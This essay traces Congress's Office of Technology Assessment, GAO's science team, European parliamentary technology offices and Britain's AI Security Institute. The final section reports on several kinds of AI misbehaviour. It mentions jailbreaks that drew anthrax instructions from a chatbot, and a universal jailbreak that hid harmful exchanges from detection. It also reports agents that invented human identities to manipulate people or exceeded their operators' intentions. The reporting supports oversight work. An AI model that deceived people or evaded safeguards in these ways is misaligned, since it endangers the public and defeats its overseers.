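The House spending bill left OTA out. Amo Houghton, a Republican and long-time member of OTA's board, proposed keeping it at $15 million and moving it into CRS. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes what happened next. The House preferred Houghton's version to one with more money by 228 to 201, but then voted 213 to 214 against adding it to the bill. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two members who were trying to vote, and the chamber erupted. The next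 day the leaders cancelled the result and held the vote again. This time the House approved the $15 million by 220 to 204. (CRS's history reports that the amendment failed, but it also quotes a Senate report confirming that the House had adopted it.)

In July the Senate rejected a similar rescue by 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). Negotiators reconciling the House and Senate bills then chose to close OTA, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported. Members could then only accept or reject the entire $2.2 billion bill, and few would reject it over a $15 million item. OTA closed on 29 September. President Clinton vetoed the bill a few days later because he thought Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government, but in November he signed another with the same contents.

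So the House, where the budget-cutting campaign was strongest, had voted to keep most of OTA. If five senators had voted differently, both chambers would have held the same position, and the negotiators would have found closure much harder to justify.

### Why Congress closed it

Closing OTA saved little money. Its budget was less than 1% of the legislative branch's spending and about 11% of the planned cut. The House bill was $26 million below its spending limit, as the Democrat Vic Fazio pointed out, so the House could have kept the entire office without exceeding the limit.

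In *The Death of an Agency*, Bimber (1998) argues that Congress chose to close OTA because it was tiny and little known and had no constituency to defend it. The new majority had promised to abolish agencies, but most had powerful supporters. Closing OTA let the majority look fiscally responsible at little political risk, which Bimber calls "budget symbolism". The figures support his argument, as does a February 1995 comment in Congressional Quarterly, which called OTA "an easy kill" because it had no large, protective constituency.

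The record gives less support to resentment over missile defence as an explanation. That dispute was eleven years old by 1995. Two senior Republican senators, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, co-sponsored the Senate effort to save OTA. Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, called eliminating the office shortsighted. Ron Packard, who led the effort to close it in the House, said it had done a good job. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, though, and some senators who remembered Helms's speeches may have been glad to see OTA go. The suspicion that OTA was biased seems to have done more damage after the office closed. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Science and Congress*, published in The New Atlantis in 2004, gives this belief as the main reason Republicans opposed bringing OTA back.

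The complaint about slowness was fair. A Congress lasts two years, so a study that a committee requested six months in could arrive just as that Congress ended. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, praised some of OTA's long-term studies but later wrote that reports too often came well after Congress had decided. OTA also offered quicker help, such as briefings, testimony and comments on work in progress, but critics in its early years had complained that it produced too many short analyses. Congress had funded the slow studies for two decades, so their slowness does not explain why opponents acted in 1995.

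Packard's main public argument was that other bodies did the same work. Several did parts of it. CRS answered legislators' questions quickly, GAO mostly evaluated existing programmes, and the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, brought experts together to agree on recommendations. None routinely spent two years comparing policy options for a committee. Although the Senate Appropriations Committee also wanted to close OTA, it opposed moving the office into CRS because it considered the two organisations' purposes and methods quite different and thought a merger would harm CRS.

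Events after OTA closed also count against the overlap argument. Congress briefly asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO began technology assessments only in 2002. If other bodies had already been doing OTA's job, or had taken it over, their work should have grown more. It is also possible that Congress didn't miss the studies much, which would be an equally serious problem for OTA's supporters.

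The Federation of American Scientists thinks OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. Committees asked for more studies than OTA could do, so the lack of demand was among other members. A representative who didn't chair a committee couldn't order a study and might never have dealt with the office, although OTA sent every member its summaries. Grant Tudor and Justin Warner argued in 2019 that OTA's influence was limited to a very narrow constituency because it answered mainly to its board, whose twelve seats amounted to 2% of Congress.

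Those few users could also lose power in a single election. Five of the six Democrats on OTA's last full board chaired important committees, and all five lost their chairs when Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995. The new House leadership never appointed its six members of the next board. OTA entered the budget fight with its strongest supporters in the minority and half of its board seats formally vacant.

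Bimber's explanation therefore accounts best for why Congress chose OTA for elimination, while OTA's narrow base of users best explains why so few members fought hard to save it. Although 220 representatives and 45 senators voted to keep something like OTA, a member who supports an office because it sounds useful will give it up more easily in a negotiation than one whose staff call it every week.

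### Competence without protection

OTA did well on the tests of expertise. It kept a permanent core of staff for two decades, survived the loss of its founding director and improved its methods after the troubles of 1977. These strengths did not stop Congress from ending its funding in a 1995 spending bill.

Having a statute didn't protect OTA either. The law defined its board, its powers and its director's term, and Congress never repealed it but stopped funding the office. OTA still has legal authority to conduct studies, but it has no staff to do so. Britain's post of government chief scientific adviser, by contrast, has lasted since the 1960s without any basis in statute.

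The House plan would have kept about 140 of OTA's 190 jobs. The final version provided severance pay instead, and the teams broke up. Many of the temporary researchers would have left anyway when their studies ended. Some prominent alumni stayed in public life. Gibbons had already left to run the White House's science office, and Carter, whose paper had annoyed the Pentagon, later became secretary of defence. Their careers show the quality of the people OTA attracted, but an adviser to the president cannot help a congressional committee question the president's officials.

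The written work lasted better. OTA's staff put more than 100,000 pages of reports and papers on a set of CD-ROMs, and the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University still host archives online. In 2006 Holt said that many of the reports were still useful. Other countries also copied the office's methods, so technology assessment continued abroad after Congress abandoned it. But Congress can use the archive only for questions asked before September 1995.

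### Attempts to bring it back

The 1972 act is still law, so Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. Supporters have therefore tried to revive it through spending bills as well as new legislation. The main attempts, mostly taken from CRS's list, are below.

| Year | Proposal | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Holt's bill, with 87 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No vote |
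| 2003 | Holt's bill, with 65 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No vote |
| 2007 | Part of Senator Chuck Hagel's energy bill | $25 million a year | No vote |
| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments to House spending bills | $2.5 million each | Rejected |
| 2016 | Mark Takano's amendment | $2.5 million | Rejected, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 | Takano's amendment | $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2019 | Spending bill from the House Appropriations Committee | $6 million | Left out of the final law |
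| 2025 | Request from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | No funding |
| 2026 | Bill for a Congressional Office of Technology | None specified | Introduced on 29 October |

The House also voted 115 to 252 against a 2004 amendment by Holt to replace some of OTA's capabilities, according to AIP's *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). The 2016 vote was much closer, but still a clear defeat. Several of the $2.5 million proposals would have taken the money from Capitol building maintenance funds.

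Supporters came closest to reviving the office in 2019. Behrens (2019), in *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*, reported that the House Appropriations Committee had approved $6 million for it. The final budget law left out the money, and a review for Congress that year favoured strengthening other bodies instead. The Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported the latest request for the same sum.

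These sums would have bought a much smaller office. OTA's 1995 budget was worth about $33 million in 2019 dollars, so $6 million would have covered 18% of it. At OTA's cost per employee, that would pay for about 34 people instead of 190. A staff of that size might be enough for useful work on AI and a few other subjects, but it couldn't cover everything from energy to health as OTA did.

The bills have also tried to fix the weaknesses that hurt OTA. In 2019 Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced versions that would have let any member request a study, though the office could decline. They would also have let staff give quick briefings and help members draft technical legislation without waiting for the board. Takano's allies tried again in July 2023 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Reps. Foster, Takano, Casten, Beyer, and Sen. Luján Lead Effort*, 2023). Graves and Schuman propose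 their own successor, the Technology Assessment Service.

In 2026 AI became a leading argument for reviving OTA. In September, Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) called for Congress to rebuild its technical staff. Tudor, who had criticised OTA's narrow constituency seven years earlier, argued for bringing it back in the age of AI in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026). Takano introduced the latest bill at the end of October with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. The announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), lists AI first among the technologies that Congress needs help to understand.

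The proposed office described in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplication. It could take on scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year.

The two-week deadline would help with the old complaint that OTA was slow and give ordinary members a reason to call the office. But a two-week answer has to come mostly from what the staff already know. OTA's permanent employees could have answered that quickly in their own fields, while an office that relied on one-year visitors would often have to learn the subject first. Visitors from AI companies would also bring the conflicts of interest that come with any company secondment, and two weeks leaves little time for the outside panels and reviewers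 that OTA used to balance its reports.

The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a competing proposal that still needed sponsors in July, would create a congressional science and technology adviser's office. The office would direct members' questions to existing experts at CRS and GAO and do extra research only when a question fell outside their remit. This would probably be cheaper than a new OTA and easier to defend against the charge of duplication, but it would add few specialists.

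When Takano introduced his bill, Congress had about two months left to pass it. If it doesn't, he and his allies will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027. Even if the bill passes, appropriators will still have to fund it.

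## What followed: the GAO team and Europe's parliamentary offices

After closing OTA, Congress slowly rebuilt some of the same expertise inside GAO, its auditor. GAO wrote its first technology assessment, on biometrics for border security, under a pilot that began in 2002. Outside evaluators praised the report but warned that auditing and technology assessment need different cultures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress*. Few other assessments followed, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) counts 16 from 2002 to 2019, about one a year.

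At a 2018 hearing, Senator Orrin Hatch, who had tried to save OTA in 1995, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could survive without charging its users. Washington Monthly credits the embarrassment of that year's hearings with pushing Congress to act. House appropriators ordered a study of the options, as the R Street Institute's *GAO versus the ghost of OTA* describes, while Senate appropriators urged GAO to create a dedicated office. GAO formed its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 without waiting for the study.

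### The 2019 review

The National Academy of Public Administration published the study the House had ordered, *Science and Technology Policy Assessment*, in 2019. Its five-member panel drew on interviews with 127 people and found modest gaps in three of the services Congress needed: access to outside experts, personal advice, and reports that take less than a year. It found a larger gap in "horizon scanning", the search for technologies that may matter in future. The panel then scored three remedies on how easy each would be to set up (feasibility), how likely it was to last (viability), and how well it would meet Congress's needs (desirability).

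| Option | Feasibility | Viability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and CRS | High | High | Medium |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High |
| Strengthen both and add a science adviser's office | Medium | High | High |

The panel recommended the last of these. Even assuming that a new agency would do good work, it doubted that Congress would keep one. OTA was easy to close partly because Congress can pass a technology law without a technology assessment, whereas it needs the Congressional Budget Office's analysis to complete its annual budget resolution. GAO's assessments are no more essential than OTA's were, but they are protected because they are produced within an agency whose audits Congress values.

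OTA's supporters disagreed about who should make this judgement. In *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019), Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Representative Mark Takano, said that deciding what Congress could defend wasn't the panel's job. He also thought a lone science adviser would be harder to defend than an OTA with a bipartisan board and committees that used it. At a hearing that December, the Democratic chair of the House science committee said GAO was still far from filling the gap, while the senior Republican warned against remembering OTA through "rose-colored glasses" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Experts Needed*, 2020).

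The review had little evidence of what legislators wanted. Only 24 of the people interviewed were current congressional staff, and the only sitting member was Bill Foster, who wanted OTA back. Some staff replied that they were too busy to talk, which lends some support to a criticism Tudor and Warner (2019) had made a few months earlier in *The Congressional Futures Office*. They argued that Congress already received more expert information than it could absorb, so neither a new OTA nor a larger GAO team would solve the problem. They quote a Senate aide who had asked GAO to study facial recognition. GAO needed six to eight months just to staff the project, so the aide was doing the research alone.

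The panel partly agreed with them. It proposed an adviser who would have helped each major committee hire a scientist, and it wanted Congress to treat its recommendations as a whole. Congress acted on only some of them. The 2020 budget gave GAO an extra $40 million, with an unspecified share for science staff, but provided nothing for the adviser's office, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). Congress therefore funded more analysis, but not the office that would have helped committees hire scientists to read it. The Tech CONNECT Act of 2026 proposes a similar office.

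### What the GAO team produces

The team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 98 a year later and 166 by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO expected the team to reach 175 in 2025. Congress had paid for a group almost as large as OTA without agreeing to revive OTA itself.

However, the team also spends much of its time auditing federal science programmes. It issued 23 audits in the 2024 budget year but only six technology assessments in calendar 2024. The counts below cover 2019 to early 2025 except where stated. The time given for a full assessment is the review panel's 2019 estimate, and the team has since made some assessments shorter and faster.

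| Product | Usual time | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advice to a committee or member | As little as 24 hours | Over 90 in 2024 |
| Two-page "spotlight" on a technology | About three months | 53 |
| Technology assessment | One to two years | 32 |
| Audit of a federal programme | Varies, with some under nine months | 67 |

GAO's best-known work on AI is its 2021 accountability framework, which sets out practices for governance, data, performance and monitoring. The framework is a guide to using AI responsibly in government, so it is more useful for auditing an agency's system than for examining an AI company. The team's assessments deal more directly with AI companies. They cover how developers build generative AI and what data they train it on, and in 2025 they also covered its effects on people and the environment. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) also lists an assessment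 of AI for cybersecurity among the team's finished and continuing work.

GAO's advice on draft laws may matter more than these reports. In 2023 and 2024 its experts gave technical advice on AI more than 67 times. They worked with one committee's staff for six months on several important AI bills, sometimes replying within a day. A permanent team can do this because its members already know the subject.

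None of this is model evaluation, but one of the team's audits suggests how GAO could attempt it. In 2023 the team bought 12 brands of prenatal supplement and paid an accredited laboratory to test them. Eleven didn't fully match their labels. GAO could commission a similar test of whether an AI model on public sale behaves as its developer claims, without needing its own laboratory. But the testers would have only a customer's access to the model, and someone at GAO would have to be able to judge whether the test was hard enough.

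### Whether Congress uses it

By GAO's count, nearly half of Congress's standing committees asked for quick scientific help over two years. These requests are good evidence of demand, since busy staff don't keep calling an office that doesn't help them, but they don't show whether the advice changed any bills.

A clearer case is the Department of Homeland Security's plan to use machine learning to detect biological attacks. In 2021 the GAO team concluded that limits in the underlying technology could cause more false alarms. According to Washington Monthly, the department accepted the assessment and withdrew the programme, at least temporarily.

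The same article gives a much less favourable assessment of the team's work on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor factories. The team compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees, and the law reflected many of its ideas. But the advice arrived late in the drafting, and most of the options came from other people's reports or experts GAO didn't name. The team's director, John Neumann, said its influence was probably limited.

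The influence of audits is easier to trace because they make recommendations, and someone can check whether agencies carried them out. By early 2025, agencies had carried out 94 of the team's 210 recommendations, or 45%. Like OTA's assessments, the team's assessments offer options instead, so their influence is just as hard to trace.

### Technology assessment inside an audit agency

Being part of GAO gives the team powers that a small new office would struggle to get. GAO has a legal right to agency records, including classified ones, as it told Congress in 2019. In principle, the team could use this right to examine how CAISI tests frontier models and whether CAISI's conclusions follow from its results. The right mainly covers government bodies, so GAO couldn't use it to demand an AI company's internal test results. The team also lends its scientists to the rest of GAO and contributed to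 212 reports in 2024, which gives other auditors a reason to want it to survive.

Critics usually say that auditors look backwards, checking whether a programme met a standard, while technology assessment has to consider what may happen next and what Congress could do about it. Peter Blair, the former OTA assistant director, feared that GAO's culture "creeps into its technology assessments". GAO has tried to address this by including policy options in its assessments and, since November 2024, publishing papers on future technologies. Panels of outside experts advise on each study and outsiders review the drafts, but critics want stronger peer review and want outsiders to help write the reports.

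A more serious limitation is that GAO mainly serves committee chairs and the senior members of the minority party, so a junior member has little chance of getting a study started. OTA had the same weakness, and GAO seems to have learned from it. GAO's senior officials contacted more than 150 individual members in 2024 as "ambassadors", and its scientists hold regular sessions in a House office building. These efforts give ordinary members some contact with the team, though not the power to set its agenda.

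Graves and Schuman would go further by strengthening the GAO team and creating a new OTA to work alongside it. Other proposals would give the team a board of legislators like OTA's. Tim Persons, who used to help lead the team, thought this unlikely because GAO guards its independence from members of Congress. GAO's reluctance is understandable, since OTA's board lost its most powerful members in a single election.

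The team also has no budget line of its own. This probably makes it safer from Congress, since an opponent looking for agencies to abolish won't find it listed. But GAO's leaders can shrink the team without a vote. They also have to put requests and legal mandates from Congress first, and these take up at least 95% of GAO's resources, according to Brown. GAO often starts technology assessments on its own initiative, so they are among the easiest work to postpone when money is short.

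GAO is now short of money. Its direct funding has been flat since 2024, and its 2027 request would pay for 10.2% fewer staff than it had at the end of the 2024 budget year. More than 120 employees left in a first round of early retirements and buyouts, according to FedScoop. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half, but the final law didn't make that cut. The team was still on the organisation chart that GAO (2026) published in February. If it shrank in line with the rest of GAO, it would go from 166 people to about 149.

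### Four European designs

European legislatures began setting up offices in the 1980s, partly inspired by OTA. These offices are far smaller than GAO's team and differ mainly in who does the work and who controls it.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) opened in 1989 with donations from legislators, scientific societies and companies. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. This is an encouraging precedent for TechCongress because legislators used a service others had paid for and then decided to keep it.

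POST has a couple of dozen staff at most, under a board of MPs and peers from several parties and some outside scientists. It specialises in briefings of a few pages, which take months rather than years to produce. PhD students on short fellowships write many of the drafts, and outside experts review them. POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023, a briefing on the policy implications a month later, and two on AI in mental healthcare in January 2025. Its staff also advise committees on their inquiries. A short briefing is a good way to give an MP a basic understanding of a subject, but it is almost impossible to isolate its effect on a law.

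Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, pays a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). The institute has held the contract since 1990, sometimes with partners, and has to win it again about every five years. TAB has roughly a dozen researchers and costs about €2 million a year. Members from each party group on the Bundestag's research committee choose the subjects and try to agree on them unanimously. A full study often takes a year or two. One of the best known, on what a long power cut would do to Germany, became a common reference for emergency planners.

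TAB can also work quickly. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the committee asked for a study of such systems, and TAB published one the following April, in time for a public hearing. The contract gives the Bundestag access to a much larger institute whose researchers are also supported by other projects. But the expertise belongs to the contractor, so if the Bundestag chose another institute, it would lose most of the people who understood the reports it kept.

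In France, by contrast, legislators do the studies themselves. A 1983 law created the French parliamentary office, OPECST, which has 18 deputies and 18 senators, in proportion to party strength. Two or three members, often from different parties, usually lead a study. They hold hearings, visit laboratories and sign the report. A small staff of parliamentary officials and a council of scientists help them. A centre-right senator, a Socialist senator and a deputy from the far-right National Rally led the office's November 2024 report on generative AI.

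OPECST has the clearest evidence of influence among the four. Christian Bataille, a deputy, led its 1990 study of radioactive waste and then steered the resulting law through the National Assembly in 1991. OPECST's design deals directly with the problem Tudor and Warner saw in Congress, because the legislators who study the evidence also vote on the laws. But a legislator who has spent a year learning about AI may lose the next election, and politicians who write their own reports may be less willing than outside analysts to publish an unwelcome finding.

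The Danish Board of Technology, founded in 1986, became famous for the consensus conference, in which about 15 ordinary citizens question experts for several days and then write recommendations. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, the Danish parliament kept research on genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology programme. But legislators didn't run the board, and its funding, about 10 million kroner a year, came through the research ministry. A new government took office in October 2011 and within weeks dropped the funding from its first budget.

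The board became a nonprofit foundation in 2012 and has since relied largely on project grants. It ran public consultations on AI for the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme. Some of its expertise therefore survived, but the Danish parliament lost an adviser that was legally required to serve it.

### Which features go with survival

| Office | Cross-party control | Size or cost | Usual speed | Host | Outcome |
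|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Yes | $22 million in 1995 | 18 to 24 months | None | Closed in 1995 |
| GAO team | No board of its own | 166 staff in 2024 | A day to two years | GAO | Running since 2019 |
| POST | Yes | A couple of dozen staff | Months | Parliament's administration | Running since 1989 |
| TAB | Yes | About €2 million a year | Often one to two years | Research institute | Running since 1990 |
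| OPECST | Yes, members lead studies | Small staff | Often about a year | Parliament's administration | Running since 1983 |
| Danish Board | No | About 10 million kroner a year | Varied | None | Lost state funding in 2011 |

Having a host institution is the factor that best matches which offices kept their funding. OTA and the Danish Board were standalone bodies, and both lost their funding within a year of a change in power, when a new majority could cancel them as separate budget items. The other four are each part of a larger organisation that has its own reasons to continue.

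Low cost doesn't seem to be enough to keep an office funded, since the Danish Board and OTA were both cheap and still lost their funding. A small budget may keep an office from attracting attention in ordinary years, but it also means few people will notice if the office closes. Speed isn't essential either, since TAB and OPECST have survived for decades with mostly slow studies. Cross-party control probably helps, because each new majority already has members who know the office, but OTA had it too and still lost its funding.

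Two other European offices don't fit even the best of these patterns. The Flemish parliament in Belgium had a small technology assessment institute with legislators from several parties on its board, and closed it in 2012. The Dutch equivalent, the Rathenau Institute, has received its money from a ministry since 1986, as the Danish Board did, and is still running.

The table has only six offices, and four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so it can suggest an explanation but can't establish one. The countries also differ in ways the table leaves out. German governments, for example, are nearly always coalitions, so one party can rarely remove an office that its rivals value. A host is still the feature most worth copying, because there is a loose pattern in the results and a plausible reason for it to work.

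A host agency may protect a team's staff better than it protects their original work. GAO could keep every scientist on the team but move them all to audits, and Congress would then lose its technology assessments again, this time without a vote. The balance between technology assessments and audits over the next few budgets will be a better sign of the team's health than its headcount.

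## A research institute inside a ministry: Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models itself, which none of the legislative offices does. Its researchers try to break models' safeguards and measure what the models can do. Like GAO's science team, AISI is part of a larger organisation, in this case a government department, but it also has direct access to the prime minister.

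### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that they had told him AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That year the government set up a £100 million taskforce chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.

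The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons for doing this work inside government. Tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. The government also needed to understand the technology better to write good AI policy. This second reason applies Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity to a ministry.

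Hogarth and his colleagues recruited from companies, universities and the intelligence services. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. A month earlier, the New York Times had put the whole workforce at roughly 100, which looks too low. The chief scientist and the research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

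The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. Other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. This gives AISI a much wider choice of researchers than an American office whose jobs require clearance. But the usual British security clearances require at least two years' recent residence in the country, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher new to Britain may therefore have to wait before working on the most sensitive tests.

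Researchers also need computers powerful enough to run large models. AISI has priority access to Britain's publicly funded AI supercomputers, a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't have to rent all its computing power from the companies it examines.

### A civil service salary with an allowance on top

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical recruits a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, sets out the full pay scale.

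| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850 to £37,850 | £65,000 to £75,000 | 43% to 50% |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805 to £50,805 | £85,000 to £95,000 | 48% to 53% |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960 to £56,960 | £105,000 to £115,000 | 45% to 50% |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475 to £63,475 | £125,000 to £135,000 | 43% to 47% |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | 51% |

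Staff at the top level earn £145,000, about twice their base salary, with an allowance making up the rest. Earlier adverts split the same total into £68,770 of salary and £76,230 of allowance. The salary has since risen by £2,755 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so total pay hasn't changed. These staff gained only about £800 a year in pension contributions, because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance.

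Many recruits earn much less than £145,000. AISI expected to fill the advertised posts at Level 4, or Level 5 for exceptional candidates.

The top rate is about $195,000, which is close to the most the US Tech Force advertised but far below what companies pay the best researchers. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and someone who gave up $2 million a year for AISI's top rate would take a pay cut of about 90%. The allowance can't match company pay, but it makes the job affordable for someone who wants it for other reasons, such as early access to models or influence on policy.

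AISI could afford to pay more. If it had 100 people at the top level, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of its £66 million annual budget. The limit on salaries probably has more to do with the political difficulty of paying some civil servants several times as much as their colleagues than with its budget.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover nearly two years of spending at the current rate. Even before the announcement, AISI had several times as much money as CAISI, which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

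### New leaders in autumn 2026

AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, so the best evidence on whether people stay comes from its senior posts. In June 2026 Adam Beaumont was interim director, Jade Leung was chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. By the end of November all three posts had changed. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI when the institute began, was now a director alongside Nate Burnikell, and AISI's website described Irving as its former chief scientist.

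Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains AISI's vice-chair and a government adviser on AI security, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. AISI can therefore still draw on her knowledge, but a vice-chair can't supervise a testing team's daily work.

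Three changes at the top in about six months would unsettle most organisations of this size, but they are little evidence of how long the researchers below will stay. Some of those researchers described their job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", the phrase US officials use for fixed-term hiring, which suggests that they don't expect to spend a career there.

Some of AISI's work would survive the departure of its staff because it publishes its software. Its main tool is Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running model evaluations. In June 2026, according to its blog, AISI also released parts of the other software behind its tests. New recruits can learn these tools before they arrive, and people outside government help find faults in them. It is harder to pass on judgement, such as knowing when a tester has tried hard enough to get a dangerous answer.

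### What the testers found

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. When a reporter visited in May 2026, four AISI experts were trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, but after they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

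AISI passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Developers have publicly acknowledged some of this work, both in the documents that accompany their models and elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse.

Anthropic gave a more telling example that month. Testers from AISI and CAISI had found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different forbidden requests. It disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's detection systems missed them. Anthropic said it redesigned its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack rather than block only that method. The finding did change what a company built, though AISI shares the credit with CAISI.

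These cases show that companies take AISI's technical reports seriously, but not that a company would hold back a model on AISI's advice, since postponing a launch is a much bigger sacrifice than fixing a safeguard. The fixes also have limits. In December 2025, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. The report found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get past those of every system they tried, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

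AISI also measures what models can do without restrictions. In spring 2026 it found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. Narayan cited a related result when he briefed Parliament as AI minister that September (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Because the government takes its own measurements, ministers don't have to rely on companies' descriptions of their products.

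Other organisations have adopted AISI's software and its design. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, switched from its own testing software to AISI's Inspect. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to advise the government, which opened its own institute the following year and has since agreed to share research findings with AISI. AISI has a similar partnership with Germany. In July 2026 it worked with CAISI to evaluate Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Khanna mentions.

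AISI's own tests have gone wrong at least once. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that during one of the institute's security evaluations, AI agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Narayan listed AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic when he told Parliament about agents that had exceeded their operators' intentions. AISI deserves credit for reporting the incident. But a government laboratory that runs powerful agents can cause harm itself, so someone outside it needs to check how it contains them.

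### Access by agreement

AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model or document, and it can't block a release. It relies on agreements with companies, which have given it substantial access. Its staff test leading models before launch and can read the written reasoning of models from several companies. They also review companies' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

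It is less clear how much AISI's researchers learn about how companies build models. The institute describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged", but The New York Times reports that the researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. The companies decide what to share, and perhaps they discuss their general approach but withhold the details.

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because the model might find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Although AISI has no legal powers, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published results six days after the announcement.

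This arrangement is also fragile, and the company isn't the only party that could end it. In a House of Lords exchange on 16 June 2026, a minister said AISI had tested both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. A peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access to the two models for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. An order like that could shut out British testers even if the company wanted their help. A British law couldn't entirely solve this problem, because a company based in the United States would still have to obey the US government.

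A dispute in early December 2026 shows what can happen under voluntary disclosure when a company refuses a request. Anthropic had let METR examine internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then removed parts of METR's report before publication. The House of Commons business committee asked for the full version. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing parts could help competitors, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

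Parliament has had some difficulty reaching AISI too. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI gave evidence to the committee in October, on the same day as four AI companies and several of their former employees, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is reasonable for information such as how to make anthrax, but it leaves outsiders less able to judge what the institute achieves.

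### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's most prominent advice so far is a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They couldn't tell how far this would go, but they believed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

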